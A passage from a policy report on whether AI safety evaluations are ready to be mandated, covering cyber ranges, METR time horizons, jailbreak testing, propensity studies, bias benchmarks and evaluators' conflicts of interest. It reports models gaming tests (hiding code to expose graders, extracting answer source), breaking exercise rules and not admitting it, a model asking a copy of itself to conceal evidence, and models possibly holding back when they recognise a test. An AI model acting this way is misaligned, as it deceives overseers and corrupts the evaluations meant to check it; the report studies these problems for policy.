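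AISI's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, lasted slightly longer. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed one of them, The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. AISI later reported three of ten. The difference is not meaningful with so few attempts, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

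On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections with modern protections and no deliberately planted route in. A model started connected to the network but without login details, and had to gain control of the research section.

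| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. These results are much clearer than those from The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions, and the older model never succeeded. The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

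The test was easier than a real attack. No human defenders watched the network, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start. So even a national institute with specialist help can get such a test partly wrong, and a developer contesting a ban in court would emphasize the error.

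The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These statements are compatible because AISI is describing what the models can do on the test network, whereas the NCSC is talking about networks with security staff and defences that the test network lacks.

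Failures on cyber ranges are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in July, AISI treated its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results. AISI had only a few ranges, and a model that fails on one may lack hacking skill or may lose track of a long plan.

The main weakness is that these tests can become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. Once all models can solve a test, a regulator could still compare them by how much money and time they need. For example, the median cost of a successful attack fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

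The result also led the NCSC to urge British organisations to reassess their defences and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Simulated attacks are therefore ready to be required, as long as the law makes developers submit their models for testing on the regulator's current range and report the outcome, without naming a particular network or setting a permanent pass mark.

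### Long autonomous tasks

METR measures how long a task a model can handle on its own. It estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" is popular because it turns many results into one easily understood number. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got very different numbers depending on how it scored cheating.

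The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
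| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the longest tasks with no data, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

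A legislature could choose one scoring rule, but the right rule depends on what the score is for, so the legislature needs to decide that first. Cheating should count as failure in a test of whether a model can do honest software work. Some of it might count as success in a test of whether a model could escape its developer's control, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a secure system is the ability being tested.

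Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it skips some releases because its capacity is limited, so it couldn't evaluate every model that a law covered without more capacity.

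METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research work, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but it isn't based on the time horizon. Tests of long autonomous tasks are ready to be required only under a general duty for testers to publish their scoring rules, show how the result changes under other rules, and explain their judgement.

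### Automation of AI research

Legislators have recently begun to consider the danger of models building their own successors, but there is no agreed test for it. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on the same general evidence it used for its other conclusions, because that was the best evidence available.

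Inferences from past trends are least reliable when progress departs from those trends, which is when officials would most need a warning. A direct test would require giving a model an open research problem, with enough time and computing power to make progress, and then judging whether its findings were new and useful. Zero Energy shows that models can now do something like research in computer security, but the testers could check immediately whether the model had taken control. By contrast, finding out whether an idea for training a better model works may require an expensive experiment.

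Developers' own records are probably more useful for now. A company can report how much of its research its models carry out, how often staff have to correct them, and whether the work has sped up. California's proposal to make developers disclose the computing they use to automate AI development would supply part of this. Such figures describe automation already under way, so they may give little warning, and companies could define "research" differently. Only a general duty to assess this danger is ready to be required, preferably one that combines tests with internal records.

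### Safeguards

To test safeguards, AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules. The British government reported in December 2025 that the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Testers could still get past the protections of every system they had tried, and some companies' protections were much weaker than others'.

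A law requiring that no tester be able to break a model's protections would have banned every system AISI tested. The time a tester needs is a better measure because it can distinguish strong protections from weak ones, but it depends heavily on the tester. A beginner might spend a week on a model that an expert breaks in an hour, and an expert who has just broken a similar model may need only minutes. Several hours is also not long for a determined criminal, who needs to find only one method and can then share it.

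A fixed list of hostile prompts would be easier to repeat, but developers could block only the prompts on the list. Prandi and colleagues regard such lists as a complement to attacks by human experts, not a replacement.

Even a good result is useful only for a limited time. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't restore them. Strong protections on a closed model therefore give defenders time to prepare, but they can't permanently keep the ability from attackers.

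The law could already impose a general and fairly demanding duty to test safeguards. It could set a minimum number of hours for experts to spend attacking them and require developers to report every successful method confidentially. It would be premature to specify which attacks to use or how many hours a model must withstand to count as safe.

### Propensities

Testers can now detect misbehavior they didn't prompt. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules. Without being prompted to, all five broke the rules in a noticeable minority of runs. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks training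 plays a large part.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything forbidden. The models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The software AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

This research is useful, but a regulator would struggle to use the cheating rates. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so a developer could get a lower rate by rewriting the instructions, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

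A lower rate of misbehaviour also wouldn't necessarily be good news. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to hide it. In the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A critic could object that this reasoning makes both good and bad scores alarming. METR answers that testing before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

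Propensity evaluations are not ready to be required as scored tests. A clear case of sabotage or deception should still get officials' attention, but officials can learn of such cases more directly if the law requires developers to monitor their models during internal use and report serious incidents.

### Bias and other everyday harms

BBQ, the main bias benchmark in Prandi and colleagues' study, contains 58,492 questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might describe a young person and an old person in an office and ask which of them is bad with computers. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old person shows bias.

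When a test checks how a model treats ordinary users, a harmful answer is itself a small example of the harm. A biology question gives only indirect evidence of whether the model would make laboratory work easier. Testing how a model treats ordinary users also doesn't require testers to draw out hidden abilities. The test is cheap, and software can mark it.

But BBQ covers only nine protected characteristics, from a mainly Western point of view, and does little to test combinations such as race and gender. It supplied 96.4% of the questions on bias in the study, so any gap in BBQ would affect almost all of that testing. A good score also wouldn't show that a company's hiring software treats applicants fairly, because fairness depends on the whole system and the data it receives.

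Bias tests are ready to be required for this limited purpose, using new questions that the regulator keeps private. Tests for false statements are nearly ready, since TruthfulQA similarly tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Reliability tests are less ready. Prandi and colleagues found that "reliability" means several different things across benchmarks, and none of the six sets systematically checks whether a model gives the same answer when asked again later.

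Prandi and colleagues also worry that companies will report large numbers of bias and hallucination tests as evidence of general safety. A legislature could avoid this by requiring bias tests under consumer or equality law and keeping them out of the assessment of catastrophic risk.

### The families against the six conditions

The ratings below are judgements about frontier models as of early December 2026. "Full effort" means testers can try as hard as the people who might misuse the model.

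| Family | Tracks the danger | Repeatable | Full effort | Sound questions and grading | Separates the best models | Could change a decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Weakly | Yes | Partly | Mostly, if experts check | Poorly | Rarely | General duty |
| Biology uplift trials | Fairly well | Doubtful with few successes | Depends on participants | Yes | Unknown | Too slow for a release | Not ready |
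| Simulated network attacks | Fairly well | Fairly well | Partly | Mostly, despite set-up errors | Briefly | Yes | Prescribed test, for reporting |
| Long autonomous tasks | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Disputed, because of cheating | Poorly | Only with other evidence | General duty |
| Automation of AI research | Unclear | No common test | Unknown | No agreed method | Unknown | Yes, with internal records | General duty |
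| Safeguards | Fairly well | Partly | Depends on testers | Yes | Yes, by time needed | Yes | General duty, with minimum effort |
| Propensities | Unclear | Poorly | Unknown | Monitors may miss cases | Partly | Only a clear bad result | Not ready |
| Bias | Well, within a narrow scope | Yes | Matters little | Mostly | Unknown | Yes, on this harm alone | Prescribed test, outside frontier rules |

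## How do developers' conflicts of interest affect required evaluations?

A developer that tests its own model can gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result. It can get a good score without faking anything, because an evaluation involves many choices that competent people could make either way. The simulated network attack, the only test of catastrophic danger that a regulator could reasonably prescribe today, involves at least six such choices.

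### One test from start to finish

Suppose a law requires a developer to run its model ten times against a simulated company network, and to hold the model back if it takes over the network more than twice.

The developer first has to pick a version of the model to test. An early version may be less capable than the one customers will get, and testing a version trained to refuse hacking requests may not reveal what the model can do. Outsiders tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from the time that, to judge the model reliably, they would need the final version and the freedom to train it further. Practice has since improved. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports giving outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch.

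The developer decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. It can set a low token allowance or leave out a useful tool, and either choice has an innocent explanation, such as cost. Even if the regulator fixes the token allowance, the developer may still write the prompts and the software that connects the model to the network.

Timing matters most when outsiders do the testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can run ready-made tests in a week, but they have little time to fix a fault in their software or follow up an odd result. By then the company has probably also set a launch date, which makes a bad result more expensive for it.

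If the law lets developers set the threshold, they can also change it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy sorted models into risk levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Claude Opus 4 reached level 3 in May 2025, the policy described level 4 only in broad terms, without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment. A company can have good reasons to revise an early policy, but Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it and judged its own model against it.

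Somebody also has to interpret unclear results. If the model takes over the network twice, and a third time only because of a mistake in the network's set-up, the developer has an obvious reason not to count the third success. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such a decision can change the result. METR published all of them, but a developer reporting alone could have published only one.

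Developers' last choice is what to publish. In November 2026 METR released a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. That is a serious reason, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

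A developer's small choices can together make a test much less effective, even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose a test would detect 95% of dangerous models, but the developer tests a slightly weaker version of the model, with a smaller token allowance and one tool too few. If each choice makes the test miss a tenth of the dangerous models it would otherwise have detected, the test now detects only 69%. If one new model in five is dangerous, as in the earlier example, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 1.4% to about 8%.

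### How a penalty changes the incentives

Even without a mandate, a developer has some reason to look hard for dangerous abilities in its models, because it would rather find them itself than learn of them after an attack. If a required evaluation can block a model's release, the developer also has a reason not to look.

Suppose a bad result delays a launch by three months and costs the developer $300 million. If one model in five is dangerous, a test that detects 95% of dangerous models is 5 percentage points more likely to catch the developer's model than a test that detects 70%. The better test costs the developer an extra $15 million on average, not including the cost of testing. A law that required only disclosure would still give developers a reason to prefer the less sensitive test, though a weaker one, since bad results can put off customers and investors.

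In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues worry most about company-run evaluations when governments base regulation on them. A mandate could also discourage voluntary testing. An engineer who notices something odd might investigate it today, but under a mandate a lawyer might advise against creating a record that the regulator could later demand.

Legislators can reduce this conflict of interest by punishing weak testing and concealment more heavily than bad results. They can't remove it if the law blocks the release of models that score badly, because developers then still have a reason to avoid bad results. The more a law ties to a score, the stronger the case for having someone other than the developer run the evaluation.

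### Four ways to arrange the testing

| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and has the deepest access | Profits from a good result |
| An evaluator the developer hires | Brings outside methods and some distance | Wants more work or continued access |
| An evaluator the state assigns | Doesn't owe the job to the developer | May still depend on the developer's cooperation |
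| Government testers | Take no fee and can use classified information | Work for a state that buys and promotes AI |

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that hired evaluators say they "have to be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. This pressure to stay on good terms with developers doesn't depend on fees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and computing credit. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could survive financially without any one company's support. But it still needs OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

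The most direct evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, which investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they disclosed that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their disclosure shows that even careful evaluators with no fee at stake feel pressure to keep developers willing to cooperate, though it doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong.

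If the state assigns the evaluator, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. But unless the law also guarantees access, the developer can still be slow to answer questions or supply only part of the logs.

Government testers also have conflicts of interest. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a finding that one of their models is unsafe could embarrass the government as a customer. The federal testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry that also tries to attract AI investment.

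Foreign policy can also interfere with evaluations. The Trump administration temporarily stopped American developers from giving the British institute early access to their models, and lifted the block in the autumn of 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Political conflicts can also work against a developer, since officials in a dispute with a company might interpret an ambiguous result harshly. A testing body with its own statute, a protected budget and a duty to publish would be harder to pressure, whether for or against a developer.

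Thurnherr and colleagues consider both who should design evaluations and who should run them. They favour public bodies where the work needs secrecy and independence, and companies where it needs deep knowledge of a model. They also cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were high and the information sensitive. However, too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

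### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measured factories' emissions for the regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with 473 factories.

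About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the experimenters made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called "back-checks".
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for reports that matched the back-checks closely.

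Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which shows that honest reports changed what the factories did as well as what the regulator knew.

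Because chance decided which plants got the new system, differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, so a legislature that adopted random assignment without back-checks might get a much smaller improvement.

The back-checks are also the hardest part to copy. Technicians who measure the same chimney with the same equipment at about the same time should get similar readings, but two honest AI evaluators may get different results because one found a better prompt. Back-checks would work fairly well for simulated network attacks with clear-cut results, but poorly for cheating rates, which are much less stable.

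Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas a frontier mandate might cover ten developers and a few qualified evaluators. An evaluator assigned to Anthropic this year could expect to evaluate it again soon. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators routinely falsify results as the Gujarat auditors did. The trial is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in AI.

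### Bond ratings and a fraudulent laboratory

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating a mistake made before the 2008 financial crisis. At that time, companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate them and could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. The agencies gave their top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities then lost much of their value.

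Required evaluations most resemble credit ratings when the law creates demand for a favourable result. Financial rules let banks and funds hold certain bonds only if the bonds had good ratings, so sellers had a strong reason to obtain them. Developers would have a similar incentive if they could release a model only after a favourable evaluation. But conflicts of interest weren't the only reason the ratings of mortgage bonds failed. The rating agencies' models also underestimated how many mortgages could default at once, and an agency with no stake in the outcome could have made the same mistake. Independent evaluators would likewise make honest mistakes if their tests were weak.

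Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for manufacturers, who sent the results to regulators as evidence of safety. Federal investigators discovered in the 1970s that its staff had invented data, and a jury convicted three former officials in 1983. The Food and Drug Administration's good laboratory practice rules, issued in 1978, require a written plan before a study begins, a named director, a quality-assurance unit separate from the people doing the work, and preserved raw data that inspectors can examine.

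These rules still let manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, so they work by making fraud easier to detect. This approach carries over well to AI because a developer can easily save every prompt, command and reply, and an inspector can check the record for missing runs. But good records show only that a tester followed the plan, so a developer could keep perfect records of a weak test.

### Who chooses and who pays

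Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators so that developers don't pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A levy on each covered model would be a simple way to raise the money, and the regulator could then assign the work to evaluators.

Pooled fees address only financial pressure. They would not have eased METR's worry about deterring OpenAI, so a pool works best alongside a legal right of access. Purely random assignment is also a poor fit for such specialised work, since a biology group can't assess a network attack. A regulator could instead choose at random among the few evaluators qualified for each danger, rotate them between developers every year or two, and let a developer object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor.

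California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, is instead meant to limit conflicts of interest among evaluators that companies choose themselves. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not take a job if any financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Audit reports must describe their limitations, and auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting covered audits in California, and a confirmed violation can lead to removal from the register.

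These rules are sensible and address the most obvious conflicts, but they leave the main one in place because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The law presumably doesn't treat an ordinary fee as a disqualifying interest, since that would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Twelve months is also a short break for someone who may own shares in a former employer or hope to return there, though the broader ban on financial interests could cover the shares.

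Another limit is that AB 1405 applies only to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside test of a model's hacking ability might not count unless some law required it. If California's legislature adopts the November recommendations, which are not yet binding, it will need to make sure the independence rules cover model tests too.

### Control over the report and equal access

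A financially independent evaluator may still be unable to tell the public what it found. Reuters saw one contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement and wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

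The terms were tighter in a pilot at OpenAI that summer, in which METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so.

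More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for full editorial control and protection from retaliation. Full control goes too far if it lets an evaluator publish instructions for defeating a safeguard. A law could instead let developers remove narrowly defined secrets, let evaluators disclose that a removal was made and contest it, and require that the regulator receive the unredacted report. A developer would then gain little by labelling an unwelcome finding confidential, because officials would still read it.

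The letter also suggests that companies admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as their own safety staff. It would then be harder for a company to reward a friendly evaluator with better information, and disagreements between the groups would be more informative.

A mandate has to define testers' access, because the European Code's word "appropriate" can be read in many ways. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest lets testers only question the model and read its answers. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. The highest lets testers examine the internals fully and train the model further. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result. Under that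 recommendation, an evaluation that a model must pass before release would need the highest level.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources say that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

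Agreements followed within weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms of 15 October. OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of what they agreed.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with near-employee access; no company veto; METR can publicly contest redactions |
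| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; access and reporting unsettled when announced |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports; no redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
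| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that one run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring of training by examining models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what the companies promised. It still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, but METR can say publicly when it thinks a redaction goes too far. The arrangement with Faculty is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has argued against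 embedding anyone who has significant other business with the developer. The Faculty arrangement would be a good early test of AB 1405's rule on business interests.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, the evaluators don't get access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, apparently over information they shared during an outside collaboration, see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised in public. The published terms largely support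 the researchers' view, though dismissed employees may hold a grudge.

These arrangements are still much better than what evaluators had a year earlier, and no law forced either company to make them. But each company chose its evaluators, set the limits and can let the agreements expire. A mandate could keep the best terms, especially METR's right to contest redactions, and apply them to developers that have promised nothing.

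### Repeating a sample of tests

A developer that runs its own required tests has a reason to test well if someone else may repeat them. A public institute could rerun a random sample of the tests with its own prompts and tools, and the regulator could fine a developer whose weak testing missed a danger.

The fine must be large enough that careless testing costs the developer more than careful testing. In the earlier example, the developer loses *D* = $300 million from delay if it finds a dangerous ability. If it tests carelessly and misses the ability, a repeat test exposes it with probability *r*, and the developer then pays a fine *F* and also loses *D*. The expected cost of careless testing is therefore *r*(*F* + *D*), which is greater than *D* when *F* exceeds *D*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

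| Chance that a repeat test exposes the danger | Smallest fine that makes careful testing cheaper |
|---|---|
| 25% | $900 million |
| 50% | $300 million |
| 75% | $100 million |

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches $900 million only for a company with annual turnover of at least $30 billion. For smaller developers, frequent repeat tests would matter more than large fines. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost reputation, which also give developers a reason to test carefully.

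Even a good test misses some dangerous models, so the regulator would have to tell a careless developer from an unlucky one. Full logs would help, as they did after the laboratory fraud. Developers would also have to keep the tested version available because, as Charnock and colleagues note, evaluators can't independently repeat a test if an update has replaced the model.

### Scarce experts and company secrets

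Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since these experts are scarce and developers employ so many of them. A proper evaluation may also need specialists in fields as different as mental health and cybersecurity, according to guidelines by the Center for Democracy and Technology. AB 1405's 12-month rule lets former employees join an evaluator and only bars them from working on a particular audit. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, building public testing tools and brokering evaluators' access to developers, which would draw more people into the field. In the meantime, developers could run the routine tests while independent experts concentrate on ambiguous results and repeat testing.

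Security is a harder objection because people could misuse deep access to a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders could work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words, misuse a version without safeguards, or take know-how to a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

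Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, personnel screening and on-site reading rooms. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices, which never left the building. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff.

Some precautions, however, would weaken the evaluation. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Barring them would shrink an already small pool of experts and make it harder to compare developers. Observers could discourage staff from speaking openly, and METR has asked for private interviews with developers' employees. A law could reasonably let the developer choose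 the room and computer an evaluator uses, but not who sits in on the interviews.

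## Can developers or models pass the test without being safe?

An independent evaluator can run a required test honestly and still clear a dangerous model, because the developer may have prepared the model for that particular test. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A developer has little reason to prepare a model for one test when the test is used only for research, but once a launch depends on the score, the developer benefits from any change that raises it, even if the model remains just as dangerous.

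### How a known test loses its value

Suppose again that a developer may not release a model that takes over a simulated company network in more than two of ten attempts. If the developer knows the network in advance, the result can mislead officials in several ways.

| What goes wrong | Example in the network test | Does anyone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items leak into training data | The model learns the network's weak points from a write-up on the internet | No |
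| The developer optimises for the test | Staff train the model to fail or refuse on networks that look like this one | Not always; staff may simply keep whatever improves the score |
| The developer reports selectively | It runs the whole test five times and submits the best result | Usually |
| The model recognises the test | It works out that the network is a simulation and holds back | No; training can produce the habit by accident |

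Weak elicitation also produces false passes, but it can do so on a test that nobody has seen before.

A leaked answer makes a model look better on a public leaderboard, but it can work against the developer in a test for a dangerous ability, where the developer wants a low score and a model that has memorised the solution will score high. However, a developer that knows the test items can lower the score by removing the matching knowledge from the model or blocking the matching requests, while leaving closely related abilities untouched. Leaderboards are therefore good evidence of how strongly developers respond to a score, but not of whether a safety test will overstate or understate a model's dangerous abilities.

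### Fuel, exhaust and crash tests

Carmakers have faced fixed, published tests for decades. European authorities used to measure fuel consumption in a laboratory, using a set driving pattern called the NEDC. Between 2001 and 2017, the official carbon dioxide emissions of new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official figures with fuel consumption on the road for about 1.3 million cars. By 2017 the gap had reached 39%, more than four times its 2001 level.

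Most of this was probably legal. The ICCT's 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* explains that manufacturers appeared to be using flexibilities that the rules allowed, and that the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel use. Driving style and traffic also affect fuel use, but only a large change in them could explain why the gap quadrupled.

The EU began replacing the NEDC with a more realistic test, the WLTP, in September 2017. Among combustion and hybrid cars registered in Germany in 2018, the gap between official and on-road emissions was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to the ICCT. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to about 14%, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024), an increase of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over those four years, official emissions fell by 7.3%, but on-road emissions fell by only 2.3%. The ICCT had warned in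 2015 that the new test might have its own loopholes.

Volkswagen went beyond using loopholes. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* mentions that the ICCT helped uncover the cheating. The decisive evidence came from measuring exhaust on the road. Even an independent laboratory would have got the same clean result by repeating the official test.

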